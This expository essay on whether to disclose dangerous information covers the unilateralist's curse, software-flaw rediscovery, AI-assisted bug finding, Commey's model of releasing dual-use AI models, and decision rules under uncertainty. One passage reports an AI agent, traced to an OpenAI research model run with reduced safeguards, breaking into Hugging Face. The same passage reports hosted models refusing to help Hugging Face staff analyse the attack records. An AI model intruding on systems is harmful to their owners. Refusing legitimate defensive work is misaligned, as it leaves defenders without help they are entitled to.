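The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a French cryptographer, released a complete design with similar resource requirements on 1 June. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's circuits but between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney congratulated him the same day and wrote, "We should just publish openly."

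In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) gives several reasons for changing course. Announcing that you have a solution and won't share it attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number working on it could rise a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. The statistician George Dantzig, for example, once solved two open problems because he thought they were homework. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the secret.

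Some evidence for the first of these soon appeared. Gidney's post mentions that, as a direct result of Google's paper, people were setting up a public contest to improve the same kind of circuit. More than a hundred participants entered with their AI agents, and each could build on the others' published designs. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, scored each design by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of resource-intensive operations. By 26 July the best score was more than 50 per cent below Google's, although the comparison is inexact because the two circuits do slightly different jobs. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the contest paper and Google's.

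It is harder to say how much the announcement sped up Schrottenloher. Four months earlier, Gidney's team had explained a new multiplication technique in a paper on another subject, and multiplication is the part of the attack that takes the most computation. Gidney says Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and "put two and two together". Part of the secret was already public, and perhaps someone would have noticed without any announcement. Complete silence doesn't always prevent this either, since Flerov inferred the bomb project from the absence of published papers.

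Lewis and colleagues warned in 2018 that a public argument over whether to release information reveals to bad actors which approaches experts find most dangerous. They advise disclosing in whatever way helps defenders most compared with attackers, which leaves the holder options between saying nothing and saying everything. The holder might, for example, check who is asking for the information, or publish a discovery without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Practical laboratory skills, which papers rarely describe, can also provide some protection.

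By this standard, Google's announcement was better than its short life suggests. The owner of a vulnerable system could start replacing it in March, while an attacker with the complete design would still have had no computer to run it on. The announcement of toxin H was much worse, because it told the world that the existing antitoxins had failed while the people who could have shown that one of them worked were still waiting for the bacteria. In the DNA screening project, the defenders heard first and the public heard after the repair. AI companies follow the same order when they give security teams early access to a new model.

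Sometimes no way of releasing information favours the defenders against every threat. For bird flu, Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors, because publishing the mutations makes it easier to stop a natural outbreak but also helps anyone trying to start one deliberately.

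## When others hold the information or will find it

The argument from irreversibility assumes that the holder will still control the choice once she has learned what she needs to know. But suppose four colleagues also have copies of the chemist's paper. Any one of the five can publish it, so it stays secret only if all five hold back. In practice, the decision falls to whoever has the most favorable view of publishing.

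Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing the paper would do more harm than good. All five want to do the right thing, and each decides alone, with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring publication. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

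Nobody in this example has to be selfish, reckless or inclined to optimism. The holders may overestimate the danger as often as they underestimate it, but those who overestimate it stay silent, so their errors do not offset the underestimates. Auctions have the same problem, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of a painting tends to win it and pay too much.

Bostrom and his co-authors also let the size of the errors vary. If publishing is mildly harmful, by an amount equal to the typical error in judging it (one standard deviation), a single holder will wrongly favour it about 16 per cent of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one publishes is about even. Their clearest historical case is the release of rabbits in Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859 and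 reportedly said that a few "could do little harm".

The curse gives the chemist a reason to hold back if she alone favours publication, because she has probably missed something. But holding back also achieves less when many others could publish. In her original example, there was a 15 per cent chance of danger and an even chance of learning the truth within a year. If each colleague has a 10 per cent chance of publishing in that year, waiting is still better with five colleagues but worse with six. However, if all six have read the paper and stayed silent because it worries them, the chance of danger is probably higher than 15 per cent. Above 20 per cent, publishing today does more harm than good on average.

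### Restraining the most optimistic holder

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Their paper describes three ways of doing this.

The holders can share their evidence and reasoning with each other, which may settle the disagreement. But they may not know who the other holders are, and describing the danger to someone new can itself reveal the information they disagree about releasing.

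A holder who can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse on her own. She asks what publication would be worth if she were the most optimistic holder, since her decision only makes a difference in that case. In one version of the model, a lone holder should publish whenever her estimate of the value is above zero. With two holders, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four, at least 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action regardless of what the individuals are like. Holders who make this correction suffer much less from the curse. But they need to know roughly how many others hold the information, which is often hard to find out when it is secret.

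The holders can also "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but deferring in what they do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest of the five decide for everyone, cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 41 per cent to 10. A majority vote brings it below 1 per cent, because at least three people would have to make the same mistake. That last figure assumes their errors are independent. Five people from the same laboratory may share a blind spot, and then a vote adds little to one person's judgement.

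Voting also has problems. It seems unfair to give a vote to a holder who intends to publish whatever the result. Those most worried about the subject may have stopped working on it because they thought it dangerous, so a vote among people who can still publish would leave them out. It would also leave out the millions of people who would bear the consequences but have no copy of the paper. If the holders can't vote, Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that each should imagine a vote and follow the likely result.

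Scientists have sometimes managed to coordinate. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combine DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the safety of the work. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In the early 2000s a group of journal editors agreed to screen papers for material especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on it.

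### When one pessimist can block release

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. For example, all four agencies had to agree before the Patent Office lifted a wartime patent order. If each agency independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to the release of a harmless invention, at least one would object 34 per cent of the time. Scientists who agree to publish only by consensus create the same problem. Conformity therefore sometimes requires the most worried member to give way.

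A harder objection is that the principle could suppress information the public ought to have. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other officials with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept the papers secret. Many advances in science and politics also began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved.

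Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have sided with Ellsberg. They accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, if people were then too deferential for other reasons, but they think modern science is less deferential because it rewards whoever publishes first.

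The suggestion about outsiders preserves the principle but weakens it, because a holder who may choose the voters can usually get the answer she wants. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, notes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. The objection is strongest when the insiders have something to hide, as officials did over Vietnam. It is much weaker for a pathogen recipe, where the insiders are mostly scientists who would gain from publishing but hold back anyway.

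### How often somebody else finds the same thing

The chemist can try to persuade her colleagues, but not someone she has never heard of who finds the same result independently. GCHQ and Google both lost secrets to outsiders who worked them out. Researchers have measured such rediscovery mainly in software, where many people examine the same programs and their reports are dated.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that attack software flaws with no public fix. A private group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed less than 1 per cent of the underlying flaws in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7 per cent in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half.

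Governments that keep flaws for spying can cite these numbers in their favour. If a rival is unlikely to find the same flaw, keeping it secret exposes the public to little extra risk. If flaws are so plentiful that everyone finds different ones, fixing one protects people only slightly. Critics reply that even a small chance of rediscovery is too high when the damage could be severe. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the study, cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. It also points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics worry more about rivals who find a flaw and secretly use it, which the study would not count.

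*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a second study from the same year, found higher rates. It examined more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software and counted those that two different parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for Android phones. The two studies cover different flaws. People who report bugs to a software maker often search in similar ways, whereas Ablon and Bogart suspect that private exploit developers look for other flaws with other methods.

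Rediscovery also tends to come early. More than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects much internet traffic, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. Ablon and Bogart found that when outsiders discovered one of the private flaws, they often did so within the first year. A likely reason is that the same new tool or idea leads several people to the same discovery. A holder who has just discovered something with a new tool should therefore expect others to find it sooner than the yearly average implies.

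### Rediscovery with AI

AI systems that look for software flaws have made such coincidences more common. By October 2026, even freely downloadable models could find and confirm flaws without human help about as reliably as experts, according to *SoK*, a review of AI in this field (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Many more people are searching too. The main public register of software flaws credited 10,326 people with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Seventy per cent of the credits went to people the register had never credited before.

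In April, Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote on a security mailing list that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes on them had ended. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to the same list, estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Bagnall didn't give a period. If a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and the rate held steady, about four in five would have one within a year, compared with RAND's figure of about one in eighteen.

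A participant writing as ROI AI (2026), however, had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. A dozen reports from one person are weak evidence of the overall rate of duplicates, but Bagnall's estimate also comes from a single project.

Two experiments tested whether AI models could rediscover known software flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. The best publicly available model in the test, GPT-5.5, found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Two months later, *HoF-Bench* (2026) reported that models below the frontier could rediscover most of a set of flaws first found by an AI system, though no single run found most of them. Repeated runs found more flaws, and dividing the runs among different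 models increased the number further, because the models missed different flaws.

Both experiments gave the model the file containing the flaw, so they made the search easier than it would be in practice. But newer models outperform those in the first experiment, and an attacker can run a model many times.

In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw they find with AI as already public. The usual embargo is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the flaw before it is fixed. Fixes are not arriving faster. Lbath and colleagues sampled flaws reported through one large disclosure programme and found that the median time to a fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

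Dropping the embargo also has a drawback. Bagnall points out that AI makes it easier to turn a fix or an announcement into an attack, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time. Secrecy before the fix is now less reliable, but an early announcement gives attackers more help. So far, attacks don't seem to start any sooner after disclosure than they used to. Lbath and his co-authors can't tell whether this is because defenders are coping or because attackers haven't yet made much use of AI tools.

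### Publishing first

If someone else is about to disclose the information, the holder may do better to publish first. She can warn the people at risk, leave out the most dangerous details and explain the precautions, while a careless rival might do none of these. The public also benefits sooner.

Lewis accepted this only when the holder knows that the other disclosure is imminent. The chemist's numbers show how demanding this condition is. Suppose she puts the chance of danger at 25 per cent and can learn nothing more. Publishing now has an average value of −25, so she would rather not. If a rival publishes next year, the result is worse, at 60 − 100 = −40, because the benefit comes late and the harm comes in full. If the rival has a probability q of doing so, her silence is worth −40q. Publishing first is better only when

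$$-25 > -40q, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.625$$

Suppose doctors could use the extra year to prepare and so reduce the harm by 10 per cent. She should then disclose only if the rival's chance of publishing exceeds 83 per cent. If the extra year reduced the harm by more than 15 per cent, she should stay silent even if the rival were certain to publish.

When the rival is only days away, neither delaying nor publishing a few days early achieves much. The case for publishing first then depends on her releasing a safer version than the rival would. For a software flaw, that might mean releasing the fix and a warning without a working attack.

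Holders also misjudge how close others are. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because a German bomb project seemed likely. He confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

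Holders who fear being second can also bring about the disclosure they expect. If each of five holders thinks one of the others will publish soon, all five have a reason to hurry, even if none of them wanted the information out. They can avoid this only if they can find each other and trust each other's promises not to publish.

### Who has to wait

It matters a great deal who finds the information, but q does not distinguish among the people who might. If attackers will soon have an equivalent and defenders won't, secrecy mainly delays the defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a mathematical model of this problem for AI models useful for both attack and defence.

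A laboratory already has such a model, and three groups might use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can get a substitute even if the laboratory restricts access. They might develop their own, steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic adversaries can't do these things and mostly misuse what is easy to get. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money.

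The laboratory chooses between four policies. Under controlled access, people use the model through the laboratory or another gatekeeper. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it on a set date. Safeguarded open weights are released immediately, with protections that a skilled user can remove. Minimally restricted open weights come without those protections.

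Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. Adversaries do so at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 and 0.70, or about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. The total time a group spends with the capability, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ, averages

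$$A_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i+\rho)}$$

Group i's access under restriction rises with λ_i, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With ρ at 0.35, adversaries have the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders have 1.90, a difference of about two months.

At the same rates, opportunists would gain most from an immediate release. After a year of restriction, adversaries would have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute, and defenders 50 per cent. Release would raise every group's chance of having the information or a substitute to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries, 50 for defenders and nearly 100 for opportunists, who have almost no substitutes.

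The comparison can also favour restriction. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release can help adversaries more even when they find substitutes much faster than defenders do.

In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of releasing the weights over controlling access is

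$$K+\frac{\alpha u_S}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_S+\rho}$$

Here K is the advantage of release if adversaries could never find a substitute, u_S is the capability the model gives them, and α is the harm from each unit of that capability. K may well be negative. The second term grows as adversaries get faster, because release adds less harm when they would soon have had the capability anyway. There may therefore be a speed above which release is better. But if opportunistic misuse or permanent losses are severe enough, K is so low that control is better at any speed.

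If a state already has an equivalent model, restriction can no longer deny it the capability. The case for restriction then depends on stopping opportunists or preventing permanent losses, and whatever defenders could have done with the model counts against it. Safeguards hindered defenders in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. As Commey says, one incident doesn't establish how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

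### Whether a head start is long enough

Giving defenders the model first protects people only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

Suppose defenders take an average of two years (μ = 0.5), adversaries take an average of three months (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so the chance of success is about 11 per cent. An endless window would barely improve it, because the chance cannot exceed the first factor, which is one in nine.

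Faster deployment helps much more. If the defenders also took three months to deploy fixes, a one-year window would succeed about half the time. At Commey's baseline rates, where deployment takes about five months and adversaries need a little over a year, it would succeed 70 per cent of the time. So a developer planning a head start may gain more by paying people to write and install fixes than by adding months to the window.

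The formula describes one typical defender. It leaves out defenders who never finish, fixes that don't work, and the possibility that a selected recipient leaks the model, so the real chance of protecting everyone is lower.

### Comparing the four policies

Commey also compared the policies by computer, using a version of the model in which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranked slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, with controlled access third. The model capped windows at two years, so the 1.72-year length is not a recommendation.

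The baseline is only one set of assumptions, so he tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across ranges he chose. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, because the inputs are illustrative and nobody has shown that the real world is equally likely to be at any of the 2,048 points. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent when Commey widened the ranges, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4, and fell to 7.7 per cent when he narrowed them.

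The way the results change with each input is more useful. This table compares the lowest and highest quarters of four of the ranges:

| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter | Controlled access best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Misuse by opportunists | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
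| Lasting losses from the controlled system itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

How soon adversaries will acquire a capability matters, but opportunistic misuse matters more. The prospect that rival states will soon have the capability is therefore only a partial argument for release. Removable safeguards can still be worthwhile because they may deter people who wouldn't know how to remove them, even though they won't stop a state.

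The model omits one of the main reasons for withholding, which is the chance to learn more before deciding on release. The laboratory commits to a policy at the start, so it can't release its own model after finding that it is safe, or cancel the public release after finding that it is dangerous. This omission probably makes controlled access look worse than it should.

The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But one company may publish comparable weights, giving both groups a substitute on the same day. Any access advantage would then depend on who could use the weights first, and a small organisation may lack the computers to run them.

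Commey lists the quantities a real decision would require, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find an adequate substitute, how quickly access turns into working protection, and how much harm the opportunists would do. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to use them in the formulas.

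## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

Commey's formulas and the chemist's calculation both require numbers that nobody has measured. The chemist needs p, the chance that her paper is dangerous; s, the chance that she learns the truth in time; and q, the chance that others disclose it first. If she can't credibly estimate any of them, she faces deep uncertainty. Several rules exist for choosing without probabilities, and how far they support waiting depends mostly on which of the three numbers is missing.

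### Four rules applied to the chemist's paper

Suppose that only p is unknown. The chemist is certain to learn within a year whether the paper is dangerous, and nobody else will publish. As before, a safe paper is worth 100 if published now or 80 if published next year, and publishing a dangerous one does 400 worth of harm.

| | Paper is safe | Paper is dangerous | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
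| Release now | 100 | −400 | −400 | 400 |
| Wait and learn | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. It rules out release, which could bring −400. Waiting and never releasing both have a worst case of 0, but waiting is better if the paper is safe and no worse if it is dangerous, so she waits.

To use maximin, she only has to rank the outcomes, which helps when nobody can agree on amounts. But it is a poor general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows this with a choice between one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin gives up a possible 15 to get 6 instead of 5 in the worst case, even if the 15 is almost certain.

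Minimax regret also takes account of missed benefits. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best the chemist could have done, given what turns out to be true. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If she waits, her largest regret is 20, the benefit lost to the delay if the paper is safe. Her largest regret is 400 if she releases the paper now, since it may be dangerous, and 100 if she never releases it, since it may be safe. So she waits. She doesn't need an accurate figure for L, because waiting is the choice under this rule whenever L is above 20.

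Maximin and minimax regret can favour different choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might have no effect, and would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst possible outcome is −17 if the chemical is added and −12 if it is not, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest possible regret is 7 for doing nothing, if the chemical would have saved the lake (12 minus 5), and 5 for adding it, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thought that doing nothing was the precautionary choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

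A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases, using the same weight for every option to reflect how optimistic the decision maker is. If the chemist gives the best case a weight of a, release scores 100a − 400(1 − a) and waiting scores 80a. Release scores higher only if a is above about 0.95, so she would have to ignore the worst case almost completely to choose it.

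People who can't agree on a single probability may still agree on a range. Release is worth 100 − 500p on average and waiting is worth 80 − 80p, so waiting is better whenever p is above about 0.05. If committee members' estimates of p range from 0.1 to 0.4, they should all vote to wait, even if they still disagree about p.

If the range runs from 0.01 to 0.2, the members with the lowest estimates should favour release. A cautious committee might judge each option by its lowest average value in the range, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989. The lowest values are 0 for release and 64 for waiting, both at p = 0.2, so the committee waits.

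### When the paper may come out anyway

All four rules favour waiting so far, but only because the table leaves out failed learning and other people. Suppose the year of work may teach the chemist nothing. If she then publishes anyway, waiting has the same worst case as release, −400. If she instead keeps the paper in the safe, she may be withholding a harmless paper, and the largest regret from waiting rises from 20 to 100, which is no better than never releasing. She still has a reason not to publish, because 400 is a bigger loss than 100, but that reason doesn't depend on being able to publish later.

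The next example again treats learning as certain, and it adds two possibilities that involve other people. The paper is dangerous in both. In the first, it leaks whatever she does. In the second, rivals already have it, but an early release would let defenders prepare, which would reduce the loss from 400 to 100.

| | Safe | Dangerous, stays secret | Dangerous, leaks anyway | Dangerous, rivals have it | Largest regret |
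|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −400 | −400 | −100 | 400 |
| Wait and learn | 80 | 0 | −400 | −400 | 300 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | −400 | −400 | 300 |

The possible leak gives every option a worst case of −400, so maximin can no longer rank them. She could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which would favour waiting. The Hurwicz rule now favours release at any positive weight on the best case, because the worst cases are equal and release has the highest best case. This is a strange reason to publish, since the possible leak has made publishing no safer. If the paper would otherwise have stayed secret, publishing it still causes a loss of 400.

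Minimax regret copes better with the leak. If the paper will come out regardless, she has nothing to regret whichever option she chose. The rivals make more difference. They raise the largest regret from waiting to 300, the harm that an early release would have prevented. This is still less than 400, so she waits. (Never releasing also has a largest regret of 300, but waiting is at least as good in every column.)

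Write A for the loss that an early release would avert if rivals already have the paper. As long as L is larger than the 20 lost to delay, minimax regret favours release only when

$$A > L$$

For example, if the rivals would do 600 units of harm and an early release would reduce this to 100, A is 500 and she should publish. She should also publish under maximin, because the worst outcome is −600 if she waits and −400 if she releases.

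A can exceed L for some software flaws. Publishing a flaw may lead to a few weeks of attacks before everyone installs the fix, while keeping it secret may let a spy agency stay inside the same computers for years. A is less likely to exceed L for a pathogen's recipe, because defenders who learn of it early may still take years to produce a vaccine.

Average values are just as sensitive to s and q. At p = 0.15, waiting is worth 60s(1 − q) − 17 more than release. If she knows only that s(1 − q) lies between 0.1 and 0.9, waiting could be from 11 worse to 37 better than release. Uncertainty about learning and about other people can therefore reverse the case for waiting, while uncertainty about the danger barely weakens it.

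### Ambiguity and irreversible investment

Economists call a lack of usable probabilities ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Some have studied whether it should make people slower to do things they cannot undo. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider a firm that must build a factory to use its patent. The factory has no other use. The firm can build it now or next year, when the market will be in a boom or a slump. It has only a range for the probability of a boom, and it judges each option by its lowest average value across that range.

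Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 40 this year, and next year it earns 150 in a boom or 50 in a slump. If the chance of a boom is one half, building now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 25. If the chance could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent and the firm judges each option by its worst case, building now is worth 0 and waiting is worth 5, so the firm waits.

Ambiguity lowers the values of both building and waiting, but it lowers the value of building more. A firm with a factory is exposed to the whole difference between boom and slump, while a firm that has waited can decline to build in a slump. Ambiguity also lowers the value of the patent from 40 to 5. Ordinary risk, by contrast, makes the patent more valuable by widening the spread of profits while the odds remain known. Nishimura and Ozaki conclude that both kinds of uncertainty favour waiting, though only risk raises the value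 of the opportunity.

The chemist's ignorance of p works the same way as the firm's ignorance of the market. Each percentage point added to p lowers the value of release by 5 and the value of waiting by only 0.8.

Miao and Wang (2004) show in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* that ambiguity can also hasten an irreversible act. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and the investor values a gain one period away at a fifth of its size. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing would bring a gain of 5. Waiting for a second rise could bring a gain of 80, which is worth 8 after discounting at even odds, so the investor waits. But if the chance of a rise might be as low as a quarter, waiting is worth only 4 in the worst case, and the investor invests at once.

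The difference lies in what remains unknown after acting. Miao and Wang's investor gets a project of known value by acting, so only the outcome of waiting is ambiguous. The firm that builds a factory still doesn't know whether a boom is coming. People who would remain uncertain about the results of acting may have reason to delay.

Caution about unknown probabilities can favor either publishing or waiting, depending on which probabilities are unknown. Suppose reliable tests put p at 0.15, but the chemist has no idea whether she will learn more or whether rivals are close. Publishing is worth 25. Waiting is worth 8 in the worst case, in which s(1 − q) is 0 and she releases the paper a year late having learned nothing new. If she judges by worst cases, she would therefore publish today. If she instead knew s and q but not p, she would probably wait by the same rule.

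Ambiguity also affects the quasi-option value. Basili (1998), in *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, extended the concept to people whose beliefs are too imprecise for ordinary probabilities. Basili and Fontini (2005), in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, estimated it for an offshore oil field that would cost $1,600 million to develop and be worth about $1,516 million, where the company could wait up to 20 years. They used the prices at which dealers offered to buy and sell oil as the limits of the ambiguity, and found that the option was worth between $38.5 million and $38.9 million.

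They take the higher figure, as an optimistic dealer would, so by their measure ambiguity makes the option more valuable. It made the opportunity less valuable for the pessimistic firm with the patent, so attitude matters here as well as evidence. But the two oil figures differ by less than 1 per cent, and the chemist could not make a similar estimate for a secret, which has no market price.

### A plan the chemist may not keep

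A cautious person may also fail to carry out her plan, which makes keeping a choice open less valuable. Suppose the chemist thinks p could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, and judges each option by its lowest average value in that range. If the paper is dangerous, a year of study has a 90 per cent chance of revealing it, and the study never raises a false alarm. Confirming the danger is worth 200, because health officials can prepare in case someone else finds the method. Publishing a safe paper is worth 80 after one year and 60 after two.

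In January she compares two plans. She can publish after one year of study, or after two, provided she has found no danger.

$$\text{One year:}\quad 80(1-p) + p(0.9 \times 200 - 0.1 \times 400) = 80 + 60p$$

$$\text{Two years:}\quad 60(1-p) + p(0.99 \times 200 - 0.01 \times 400) = 60 + 134p$$

Both plans do worst at the bottom of her range, p = 0.05, where the paper is probably safe and the study mostly wastes time. There, studying for one year is worth 83 and studying for two is worth about 67, so she plans to study for one year.

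The year passes and she finds nothing. The chance of danger now lies between about 0.005 and 0.09. Publishing is worth least at the top of this range, about 36, because the study may have missed the danger. Another year of study is worth least at the bottom, about 60. Studying has the better worst case, so she goes on studying, although in January she intended to publish if the result was clean. By her reckoning in January, this change of plan leaves her about 16 worse off.

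With any single value of p, she would have kept to her plan. She changes it because she uses different ends of the range for different options, and the end that matters most changes over time. The problem doesn't arise in the simple table, where danger is never the better possibility whatever she does, so she can use the top of the range throughout.

*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) analyses this behaviour in general. In one example, the head of a biotechnology company is looking for proof that a drug works. At first she fears that the search will be futile, so she plans to give up after a certain time. When that time comes, she fears that the drug does work and she has just been unlucky, so she continues.

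If she foresees this, she may stop well before a person with a single probability would think it reasonable, to keep her later self from searching too long. Similarly, a laboratory director who expects her successors to study a paper forever might publish it too soon. Auster and colleagues find that greater ambiguity strengthens both the tendency to search too long and the tendency to stop too early.

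Forgetfulness or fear of blame can keep a safe paper secret, but so can a conscientious reviewer who applies a cautious rule at every meeting. Nishimura and Ozaki, and Miao and Wang, avoid this problem by restricting the sets of probabilities that people may use, so that each plan looks as good later as it did at the start.

Hill (2013) argues that the conflict between caution and consistency depends on how one states it. Consistency requires a person's plans to match her later preferences only in the situations she foresaw, not in every situation a theorist might pick. Under this condition, people can be both cautious and consistent. Hill adds that new information never has a negative value for them, as long as it doesn't compromise other information. This helps a chemist who decided in January what she would do after a clean result, but it offers less to one who never thought about it.

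### The precautionary principle

In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference adopted the Rio Declaration, which states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A group of scientists, lawyers and officials wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, so the chemist would have to prove that publication was safe. The Rio version would only stop her from using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about the danger.

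These are versions of the precautionary principle, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner has given the best-known defence of reading it as maximin. He admits that maximin is unreasonable in general. Drawing on John Rawls, he would apply it only under four conditions:

1. The decision makers have no reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
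3. The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The complete recipe for a virus that might start a pandemic could meet all four conditions. Most people would give up an interesting paper to avoid a realistic chance of millions of deaths. The result of the dexamethasone trial clearly fails the second condition, because patients on ventilators cared a lot about the gain from publishing. The fourth condition also helps the chemist, because without it anyone could change the answer under maximin or minimax regret by inventing a far-fetched rival who already has the paper.

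The second condition also depends on the cautious option guaranteeing a tolerable minimum. Withholding information cannot guarantee that minimum if a leak or a rival can cause the same loss, so Gardiner's conditions support withholding only when the holder has real control over the information.

Philosophers have also attacked the principle itself. Martin Peterson proved that precaution of this kind conflicts with other plausible requirements of rational choice, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proof to people who have no precise probabilities or can't compare all the outcomes. But someone can accept the proof, reject maximin, and still decide not to publish because they think 400 is too much to risk for 20.

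*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people lack precise probabilities and prefer to assume unfavourable ones. Others give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. The difference matters when a committee decides whether to fund more study. If a study put the chance of danger at exactly 2 per cent, members who only disliked the ambiguity would vote to publish, because at those odds publishing is worth more on average than waiting. Members who disliked the risk itself might still refuse, in which case the study would not have changed their votes.

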